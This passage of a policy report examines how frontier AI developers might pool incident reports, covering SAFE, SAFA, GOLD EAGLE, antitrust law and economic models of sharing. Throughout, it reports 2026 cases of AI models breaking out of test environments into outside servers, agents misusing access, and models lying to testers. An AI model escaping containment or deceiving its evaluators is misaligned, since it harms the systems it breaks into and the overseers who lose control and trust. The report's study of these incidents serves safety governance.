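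Andersen did not want the government to duplicate what private companies already had, and he wanted to design the center well enough that industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". By the end of September, industry had proposed both SAFE and SAFA. The delay left plenty of room for them, though neither is quite an ISAC and their founders had other motives too.

CISA, which was discussing the center, also seems to have lost influence. In the autumn the White House set up an AI task force whose work includes cybersecurity. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reported that public discussions of the task force had left out CISA, and that experts thought the group might therefore struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. On 12 November the task force discussed standards for AI developers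 and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). Those reports would come from the victims of attacks, so a developer would not learn from them about another developer's faulty test.

Another obstacle is that the US government does not include AI among its 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it, with CISA as the lead agency. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), designation brings free federal services, including help with incident response and tailored threat intelligence. Designation would also help a pool of developers show that it handles critical infrastructure information,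 which the legal definition of an information sharing organisation requires.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that he expected frontier models to get this status eventually, perhaps as part of an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicted a bureaucratic fight over which agency would lead. The Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have become more prominent in AI security under Trump, so CISA would have strong competitors.

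### GOLD EAGLE: software flaws that AI finds

GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July 2026, deals with flaws that advanced AI models have found in ordinary software, such as a weakness in a program that hospitals use. It is not the missing AI-ISAC, although both bring AI developers together with the operators of essential services and both involve CISA.

Suppose Developer A's model had reached the hosting company's server through an unknown flaw in the server's software. Developer A could report that flaw to GOLD EAGLE, and the report would help the software's maker and other users. But GOLD EAGLE has no obvious place to report how Developer A misconfigured its own network or why its model attempted the break-in, and other developers would need to know both.

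The clearinghouse has moved much faster than the AI-ISAC. Trump ordered it on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, and it was already receiving reports and prioritizing patches when the White House announced it six weeks later, according to CyberScoop. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought important questions about it remained open two weeks after the launch.

*US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story published in Claims Journal, reported that the arrangement includes developers of open-source models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross did not name any participating developers.

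Incentives probably explain the difference in speed. A developer that reports a flaw in somebody else's software demonstrates its model's abilities and does a public service, but it has much less to gain from describing its own mistake.

### SAFE: confidential reports and public lessons

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest to a pool for the developers' own failures. The Open Secure AI Alliance, then led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It published a draft of SAFE on 4 August. The drafters came from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which had just been the victim of a breakout.

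The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes how SAFE would handle an incident report. If Developer A reported its break-in, SAFE would keep the report confidential, make sure the hosting company knew, and review everything that might have contributed, from the model and its safeguards to the people who monitored the test. It would then look for the same failure in other organisations' reports. The result might be a public checklist, a recommended network configuration or an automated test that any developer could run.

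This separates the lesson from the report, so Developer B could use the test without learning that it came from A's mistake, and A would have less need to choose which rivals may read its account. Some detail would be lost, and a very specific lesson might still point to A. But for a firm that fears its competitors, this may be better protection than a label that relies on their discretion.

The draft's backers took their model from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is voluntary and confidential. Pilots have reason to trust it because NASA does not regulate them, and the American aviation regulator limits the penalties for many unintentional violations that they report promptly. SAFE could copy the confidentiality, but a private alliance cannot promise that a regulator will be lenient with A. The draft would leave existing legal and contractual duties in place.

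SAFE's plan to notify affected organisations promptly could also deter some contributors. In a case like the Medicare break-in, where OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving notice, someone else might press for earlier notice or send it themselves. Earlier notice would help victims, but a developer that wanted to control the timing might delay its report to SAFE. The published summary does not make clear whether the contributor could veto a notice or who would read the original reports.

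Access to original reports is sensitive because several alliance members sell security products, and traditional centers often exclude such vendors. The draft recommends neutral, independent governance so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. The alliance took a step toward this in September, when it moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects (Techzine, *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*). A neutral host makes the scheme more credible, but the scheme would still need rules about which individuals may open a report.

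Outside specialists liked the emphasis on near misses. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that the usual system for software flaws fits AI agents badly. When a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no flaw to number or patch to issue. An agent that probes a boundary and fails leaves even less of a public trace, yet Krell thought such cases would be the most valuable to share. OpenAI's experience supports this, since its staff had seen agents misusing a shared software service weeks before the break-in.

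But SAFE lacked the most important contributors when the alliance proposed it. The alliance had grown in a week from about two dozen founders to more than 120 organisations, including BlackRock, Visa, Intel and Capital One. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, and none is known to have joined since. Some frontier developers are involved, since Amazon and Microsoft contributed software to the alliance. However, sharing a tool is much easier than sharing an embarrassing incident, and joining the alliance does not commit a company to using SAFE.

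The three companies absent from SAFE all back Akrites, another Linux Foundation project, alongside Nvidia, Cisco and Red Hat. Akrites coordinates repairs to important open-source software that AI might help attackers exploit. A general dislike of Nvidia or the Linux Foundation is therefore unlikely to explain their absence from SAFE. The kind of information involved may explain it, because Akrites, like GOLD EAGLE, handles flaws in other people's code. Another possible explanation is that the three already had the Frontier Model Forum and were planning a body of their own.

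### SAFA: rules from three developers

That body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body on 14 July 2026, according to the Chinese financial news report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

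*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that story by 李, gives the fullest account of SAFA's planned work. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this, but part of the working group doubted that it had enough resources.

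SAFA would therefore write rules about reports and might never run a pool. Published accounts do not establish whether reports would go to SAFA, other developers, the government or the public, and a company's willingness to report candidly depends heavily on who receives the report. If SAFA chose a narrow audience, it could strengthen sharing by requiring members to send near misses to a body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

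A common definition of an incident would be useful even without a pool. Google explained its silence about three break-ins partly by saying that they did not involve a misaligned model. A rule covering any unauthorised access to an outside system would have removed that excuse. But the three companies planning SAFA all had breakouts in 2026, and they would have a large say in which future breakouts count as incidents.

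#### The comparison with FINRA

The companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, as their model. This precedent appeals to them because an industry body can hire specialists and change its rules faster than a legislature can.

But FINRA has government backing. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. It can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled firm may be unable to stay in business. SAFA would have no government supervisor under the present plan, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. A developer that disliked a reporting rule could presumably leave and keep selling its models, with some damage to its reputation.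 FINRA's success at keeping members is therefore weak evidence that SAFA could keep its own.

The companies at first wanted federal involvement. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order for it. 李 reports that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, while Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration; these explanations could both be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further. Published accounts of that message mention no promise by the companies to share incidents with one another or with the government.

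#### Objections from outside

Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry. Three large companies would help decide which models count as frontier models and what testing they need. A small developer of open-source models might then face expensive requirements that it had no part in writing. The planners seem to have considered this concern, since they do not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers at first. The standards could apply to those firms later if their models became capable enough.

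That concession weakens SAFA as a source of incident reports, since Meta, which had its own breakout, would start outside the rules. The split between the two proposals is also awkward. The firms missing from SAFE are the ones planning SAFA, and the chief executive of Nvidia, which led the drafting of SAFE, opposed the plan that SAFA grew out of. If the two groups don't share reports with each other, a fault that appears once in each may look like two isolated accidents.

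Another objection is that companies should not supervise themselves. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan reports similar criticism from Nick Clegg, a former senior executive at Meta. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested to The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem. The Forum's lack of published results lends some support to this criticism.

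### How researchers ranked incident sharing

Security specialists at least agree that the problem deserves attention. Their panel ranked incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. To produce these rankings, Gekker and colleagues first interviewed senior experts in AI governance, cybersecurity and AI development. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored the most promising ideas at a workshop. Seven more experts judged how difficult each idea would be to carry out, and the researchers combined all these answers to calculate cost-effectiveness.

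Sharing's lower place in the second ranking suggests that the panel thought it was valuable but fairly hard to achieve. An online collection of security tools and guidance, which would not require any company to reveal a failure, came first for cost-effectiveness. Still, sharing and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents were the only ideas to make the top ten on both lists.

The study discloses an important conflict of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, the testing company whose misconfigured systems contributed to several of the breakouts, and two of them founded it and own shares. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The disclosure lists red-team testing, audits, security standards and public-private partnerships as recommendations that could bring the company business, but not incident sharing, so this ranking is probably less affected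 than some others. RAND, the research institute where several of the other authors work, also had independent reviewers check whether the design favoured the authors' interests.

The paper describes the field as of early 2026, so the panel probably did its scoring before the summer. The panel called for trusted systems that connect AI developers, the rest of industry and government. MITRE's scheme names few frontier developers as collaborators, SAFE lacks three of the largest developers, and SAFA's planners have left the government out. The AI-ISAC could in principle include all three groups, but it does not yet exist.

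## Antitrust law: may AI rivals share incidents, and do they need an exemption?

AI developers that share incident reports would be competitors exchanging information in private, which American antitrust law sometimes forbids. Sharing most incident reports is probably lawful, but the law is unclear in places, and a mistake can be expensive because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. In 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed an exemption for AI security. The debate over it soon became mixed up with AI companies' much more ambitious request for permission to slow down development together.

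### How courts judge an exchange

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means that good intentions or results are no defense. They judge most other conduct under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information, even about prices, is not illegal per se. An exchange can still break the law if it harms competition, and a plaintiff can use it as evidence of a secret agreement.

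*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows what courts look for when competitors share information. An employee alleged that oil companies had shared detailed salary data and used it to hold down pay. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead. It asked how current the data were, whether they identified particular companies or jobs, and whether the public could see them. It also considered the structure of the market, since a few large firms can coordinate more easily than hundreds of small ones.

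An exchange among six frontier developers would look risky on that last point, so what they report matters a great deal. The ratings below apply these principles to Developer A, whose model broke into a hosting company. They are an interpretation of general antitrust law, because no court appears to have ruled on competitors sharing AI incident reports.

| What A does | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
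|---|---|---|
| Sends rivals an attack signature, such as an intruder's internet address | Very low | It says nothing about A's prices or plans |
| Describes a failed safeguard, such as the faulty network setting | Low | The content is technical, though A should leave out how the repair affects its release schedule |
| Describes what an unreleased model can do | Moderate | Rivals could change their own products or prices in response |
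| Tells rivals its planned launch date | High | The date is a current, specific business plan that nobody needs in order to fix a fault |
| Agrees with rivals to delay a launch | Very high | This is an agreement to restrict output, and a court might find it illegal per se |

A could move many reports up the table by removing details that rivals don't need. For example, "Our next model can break out of this type of test environment" gives rivals the necessary warning without revealing the model's name, its other abilities or its release date. Publishing a report also carries less risk than sending it privately to rivals, because customers and smaller competitors can read it too.

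American law generally lets a firm decide on its own whom it deals with, so A could usually send a report only to Developers B and D. A joint decision by all six members to shut out a seventh firm would be riskier. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news-sharing cooperative of competing newspapers, over bylaws that made it hard for members' local rivals to join. Graded consent has a small legal advantage here because each contributor chooses its own recipients, so the group does not have to agree on whom to exclude.

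### The 2000 letter and the 2014 statement

The Justice Department considered a similar plan in 2000. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, wanted energy companies to exchange information about weaknesses in their computer systems and about good security practice. It asked the department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposal. The institute promised to keep prices, purchasing decisions and future products out of the discussions. The department said it did not intend to challenge the plan, and that the exchange might even help competition if it made security cheaper.

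In April 2014, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, gave every industry the same answer. In a joint statement, they explained that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. They wrote that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to genuine sharing of this kind. They had found that, 14 years after the letter to the power industry, lawyers were still advising some companies not to share with competitors.

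The agencies do not appear to have withdrawn the 2014 statement, but they have withdrawn two broader sets of guidance. In 2023 they withdrew health care policy statements that firms in many industries had relied on. Those statements had protected certain surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and enough firms took part to hide each one's figures. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors.

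Losing the general guidelines probably matters less to the largest AI developers than some accounts suggest. The guidelines' main safe harbour covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have had trouble meeting that test. But the guidelines also explained how officials analysed information exchanges, and a company's lawyers could cite that explanation when approving one.

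The agencies are working on a replacement. They invited public comments from 23 February to 24 April 2026, according to Abbott's *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026). They were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should contain. Meanwhile, officials have given developers little guidance they can rely on. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported in April that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted a strong American AI industry but also wanted to make sure companies did not break the rules on sharing and collaboration. Another senior American official later said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before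 judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026 with Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, led the House version. The Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*, 2026), and the House bill, H.R. 9914, is with the House Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*, 2026). Neither bill appears to have advanced since.

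The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or help one another in good faith to deal with a "covered" AI security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI in order to reduce such a risk, provided that they first notified the Justice Department in writing. The covered risks are the potential for AI to do any of the following:

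- fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, through theft or distillation for example, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down the AI
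- improve itself, or help other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those four countries

This list suits a developer's own failures much better than the definitions in the 2015 Act do. A model that escapes its test environment has reduced its developer's ability to contain it. A model that lies to its testers may have reduced their ability to evaluate it, and the bill explicitly mentions deceptive activity. Near misses can also qualify, because a risk only has to be potential. A could still have trouble meeting the "substantially" requirement if the lie was about something trivial.

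The exemption applies only if no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange serves a purpose other than security. A company that receives a report must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses, or it loses its own exemption. If a plaintiff sued over the exchange, the sender would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. A careful company would therefore record why it sent each report, which adds to the work of sharing. The exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

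In other respects, the bill would protect contributors less than the 2015 Act does. It deals only with antitrust, so it would not protect a report from other kinds of lawsuit, keep it out of public records or preserve legal privilege. It also would not require Developer B to follow Developer A's restrictions on who else may see the report. The 2015 Act requires this for the information it covers, but a pool would need a contract to require it for everything else.

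### Two attempts to use the defence bill

Latta had offered an earlier version in June as an amendment, apparently to the House defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave enforcers considerably more power. Companies that wanted to coordinate a delay had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department. Either agency could remove the exemption if it determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

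The July bill leaves out the FTC and that power. If the companies prove their good faith and purpose in court, the Justice Department can stop them only by showing that their conduct would probably increase AI security risks overall. This gives companies more certainty but makes an exemption for delays harder to police.

Senators also sought an exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that they had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Nothing public shows that the provision is still in the text under negotiation. Supporters of the 2015 Act hope to renew it through the same bill, so both information-sharing measures may depend on the same negotiators.

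### The case for an exemption

In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane make the fullest argument for the bill. They think antitrust fears are a central reason developers do not work together more on security, although they accept that competition and personal rivalries may also play a part. Engineers may need to warn another company within hours, but legal review depends on the facts of each case and takes time. A busy researcher may decide that asking for permission isn't worth the trouble. Startups have fewer lawyers and lack access to the Forum's channel.

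Schnabel and Crane find the existing remedies too slow. A business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces damages for certain joint ventures that notify the government, but it generally suits formal contracts better than urgent calls between engineers. New guidance from the agencies would help, but it would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Schnabel and Crane point out that Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption only 20 months after the 2014 statement, because companies still had doubts.

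This is a good argument about urgent, informal contact but a weaker one about a standing pool. The power industry's research institute needed approval for its rules only once, and its members could then share under them without asking about each report. The Forum already has a written agreement and could ask for a letter in the same way, though it does not appear to have done so. It would need to show officials more of the agreement than it has published.

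The case for protecting agreements to delay release is different. Suppose three companies have models with similar hacking abilities, and one limits its model to trusted customers so that foreign developers cannot copy it. The other two release theirs widely, and the foreign developers copy those instead. The cautious company loses sales without preventing the copying. An agreement among all three to limit access could solve this problem, but it would closely resemble the output restrictions that antitrust law treats most severely.

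Schnabel and Crane have an interest in the bill because they developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, also lists Google and the health sector's sharing center, Health-ISAC, as supporters. Google is the only frontier developer on the list. The Forum is not listed, but Meserole told Congress that it has a policy against lobbying, so little can be inferred from its absence.

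### The case that current law is enough

Many antitrust specialists want guidance without an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its panel in November whether competitors that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One recalled a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies could change their guidance more easily.

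The Chamber published these answers without names or a vote count. Its question was about slowdowns, so the answers do not show what the panel thinks of incident sharing. Someone who rejects an exemption for a joint delay could still accept one for warning a rival about a faulty network setting, or could think such a warning is so clearly legal that it needs no exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

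Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, favours standards bodies over agreements to restrain innovation. He expects that competitors left to choose a "safe" amount of innovation would choose the most profitable amount, which is probably much lower. Courts are far more tolerant of genuine standards, which they judge under the rule of reason. This is encouraging for SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. But Hovenkamp also describes how makers of steel electrical conduit packed a vote at a fire safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its building code. Some people in the AI industry already fear something similar from SAFA.

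States might offer another route. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that states can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long exempted private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. But active supervision would involve state officials in the arrangement, and companies reluctant to share incidents may fear those officials more than an antitrust lawsuit.

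### The request to slow down together

Much of the public criticism concerned a request that went beyond incident sharing. Developers had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", a business term for building barriers that protect established firms from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption for agreed limits on development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse", though they also proposed a way to structure safety talks.

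The suspicion is reasonable because a joint slowdown could let the leading companies spend less on research while they keep charging for their existing models.

Incident sharing creates much less of this danger. Developer A's report makes B's test network safer, and neither company has promised to sell less or release later. Smaller firms could still suffer if the six largest shared fixes only with each other. The bill would let smaller developers share under the same protection, but it would not require any pool to admit them.

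Schiff and Banks put incident sharing and coordinated delays in one bill, so an objection to the delays can hold up protection for incident reports. The part on delays also has weaker limits. The list of forbidden conduct, including price-fixing and boycotts, applies only to the part on sharing. Companies would not have to wait for approval after notifying the Justice Department, and the notice would not be public. An ordinary cartel would still be ruled out, because the conduct must be solely for security. Congress could avoid most of this dispute by passing the sharing provision on its own.

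### Whether antitrust fear has stopped an exchange

The best evidence that antitrust concerns have limited discussion among the Forum's members is oral testimony from Meserole, who runs the channel. Schnabel and Crane quote him as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

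His two statements describe different things. The companies discussed identification, which fits Bloomberg's April report that three of them were sharing information to detect copying, but they avoided discussing a joint response. If that response meant that all six would refuse to serve the same suspected customers, it could look like a boycott, which raises harder legal problems than a warning about suspicious accounts. The testimony therefore shows that antitrust fear blocked talks about joint action, but not that it stopped a developer from reporting its own incident.

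Other evidence suggests that antitrust fears are real but limited. Schnabel and Crane cite a 2024 analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious legal teams were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation" between ordinary employees. Six developers signed the Forum's agreement in March 2025 without either, though they spent about a year working out the details, partly to comply with antitrust law. In September 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* reported that the three companies had been in contact over safety for several weeks, again with no exemption in force.

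Antitrust law also does little to explain the slow disclosures of 2026. OpenAI did not need an exemption to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in, because the agency was the victim, not a competitor. Google could have published the basic facts of its three cases without a private exchange with rivals. Neither company appears to have blamed antitrust law for its delay.

A legal team can still cite antitrust risk when it is really worried about embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that with legal protection companies "lose the excuse for staying silent". An exemption might therefore be useful even if the law already allows most incident reports. It would not reassure every company, since the Justice Department found that some still feared antitrust trouble years after the 2015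 Act had addressed the issue.

The Forum could supply better evidence, without revealing any incident, by publishing how many proposed exchanges its members' lawyers had stopped or cut down over antitrust concerns, and how many of those were reports of a member's own failure. If the number was close to zero, a clear statement from the agencies would probably be enough for incident sharing. If it was large, there would be a strong case for the half of the Schiff–Banks bill that deals with sharing.

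## Would graded consent keep a reluctant AI developer in the pool?

Graded consent would probably keep some reluctant developers in a pool, but only if restricted reports stay useful and firms cannot read them without contributing. No existing body offers a clean test of this. The table compares the main cases but omits the AI-ISAC and SAFA, whose planners have not settled most of these points.

| Case | Members | Common attackers or own failures | What a contributor can choose | Legal cover | Access tied to contribution | Evidence of participation |
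|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | More than 5,000 firms | Mostly common attackers | Audience, attribution, onward transfer | 2015 Act | No | Thousands join; no public count of reports |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | 105 in 2024 | Common attackers | Some control over audience; attribution, with names hidden unless the contributor agrees | 2015 Act | No | Participants fell by 65% from 2020 to 2024 |
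| CIISI-EU | 28 founders | Common attackers | Audience and onward transfer, through labels | No American-style immunity | No, though members expect one another to share | No published figures |
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | Attackers and dangerous capabilities; own failures unclear | Not published; permitted uses are the same for all | Private agreement, and the 2015 Act for some reports | Members must intend to contribute; no published minimum | Three firms reportedly shared signs of distillation |
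| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Not published | Both | No known choice; MITRE removes every name | 2015 Act for some reports | One incident to get in | No public count |
| SAFE | Not launched | Own failures | Not settled; all reports confidential | No new protection | Apparently not | None yet |

FS-ISAC offers contributors the most choice and has by far the most members, but this is weak evidence for graded consent. Automated Indicator Sharing gives contributors the same legal protection and also lets them stay anonymous, yet about two thirds of its participants left in four years. Firms seem to care at least as much about the quality of the information as about control over what they share.

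Surevine, which supplied the British government's sharing platform, argued in *countering the cyber threat through trusted and secure cross domain collaboration* that security labels and anonymity together lead to more collaboration. That may be true, but Surevine had a commercial interest in the claim, so it does not settle the question.

### What changes when the members are AI developers

A developer that reports a breakout describes its own failure to its competitors, whereas banks mostly report on criminals. To act on the report, those competitors may need to know how the developer trained its model or set up its test network. A bank can block an internet address without knowing anything about the bank that reported it.

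If one bank leaves FS-ISAC, the other members will hardly notice, but if one of six AI developers leaves, the pool loses a sixth of its members and perhaps a larger share of its incident reports. But a silent member is much easier to spot among six firms than among 5,000, and the six deal with one another often enough to hold its silence against it.

No case combines a small pool, members' own failures and a full set of choices, so some of the evidence has to come from economic models. These models cannot predict what OpenAI or Google will do, but they help distinguish a firm's fear of exposure from its temptation to free ride.

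### A model in which exposure costs nothing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, imagine two firms that each protect one set of data. Spending on security lowers the chance of a breach, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If firm 2 shares some of what it learns, part of its spending protects firm 1 as well. Firm 1 chooses its own spending, x₁, to minimise

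P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here P is firm 1's chance of a breach, L₁ is what a breach would cost it, x₂ is firm 2's spending, and θ₂ is the fraction of its information that firm 2 shares.

Suppose first that a sharing center can force both firms to share. In one of the paper's examples, firm 1 would spend 10 units on security on its own, and firm 2 would spend 8. When firm 1 has to share a quarter of its information and firm 2 half, they spend just under 7 and just over 6. Each is exactly as safe as before, because the other's information makes up for the lower spending. Under other assumptions security can rise or fall, but enforced sharing always reduces each firm's total expected cost.

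When each firm chooses how much to share, however, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 can spend less on its own security, which leaves firm 2 with less to offer in return. Embarrassment and lost customers cannot explain the result, because the model does not include them as consequences of sharing.

Graded consent works by making a report less harmful to the firm that sends it. In this model, firms withhold reports even though sending one does them no direct harm, so graded consent might not persuade them to share.

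The mechanism may be weaker among AI developers. If Developer A explains how its model escaped a test network, Developer B might cut its own search for such routes, but it might equally be alarmed and search harder. Gordon and colleagues' model is also too optimistic because it assumes that neither firm profits from the other's breach. They point out that such profits would give firms a further reason not to share, and AI developers could well win customers after a rival's failure.

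The paper also cites a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after a security incident, while about 48% said it notified nobody. That fits the prediction, but many of those companies may not have belonged to an ISAC.

### A model in which close rivals share more

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds customers and prices. Two firms that sell similar products first decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set prices. Shared information can leak and drive customers away, and this harm grows faster the more a firm shares. But sharing also makes security cheaper for the rival, and customers trust the firms more and buy more when they know the firms cooperate.

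In equilibrium, each firm shares some but not all of its information. This follows fairly directly from the paper's assumptions about leaks, under which a firm gains on balance from sharing its first piece of information and loses on balance from sharing its last.

The more surprising result is that firms share more when their products are closer substitutes. Close rivals face the most pressure to cut prices, and sharing eases it because both firms can charge more when both seem safer. Larger firms also share more. When one firm shares more, the other responds by doing the same, which fits Anthropic and Meta disclosing their breakouts after OpenAI disclosed its own.

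This means fierce competition need not rule out a pool among AI developers. However, the result depends on customers rewarding firms that share. If sharing lowers demand instead, both firms share nothing. Customers can't reward sharing they don't know about, and a hospital choosing between two AI models can't tell which developer contributed more to the Frontier Model Forum. Besides satisfying critics, publishing yearly totals might therefore give members a commercial reason to contribute.

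Graded consent should work fairly well in this model because it reduces the harm from leaks. Under Gal-Or and Ghose's example formula for leakage costs, halving those costs would double the amount each firm shares, provided that security spending stays the same and the firms were initially sharing less than half. Real firms will not follow the formula exactly, but it shows why the two models disagree. Control over reports helps a firm that fears exposure, but does little for one that would rather read others' reports than contribute its own.

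Sharing becomes less attractive when security costs rise with sales, because information from a rival makes each sale cheaper to protect and lets the recipient cut its prices. AI developers probably have many such costs, since they have to run safety filters on more requests as they gain customers. A report from Developer A that helps Developer B run its filters more cheaply might also help B undercut A.

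### Repeated dealings

Both models have only two firms, which decide once. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) allows any number of firms and lets them interact repeatedly. In the simplest version, a firm gains G from each other firm that discloses and loses L when it discloses its own information. If all six developers disclose, each ends up with 5G − L, which is positive as long as L is less than 5G. But each could save L by keeping quiet, whatever the others do, so in a single round nobody discloses.

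Repeated interaction can change this because members can stop cooperating with a firm that stops contributing. This threat works if the firms care enough about future reports and have some idea of who is cooperating, either from a rating system or by comparing impressions.

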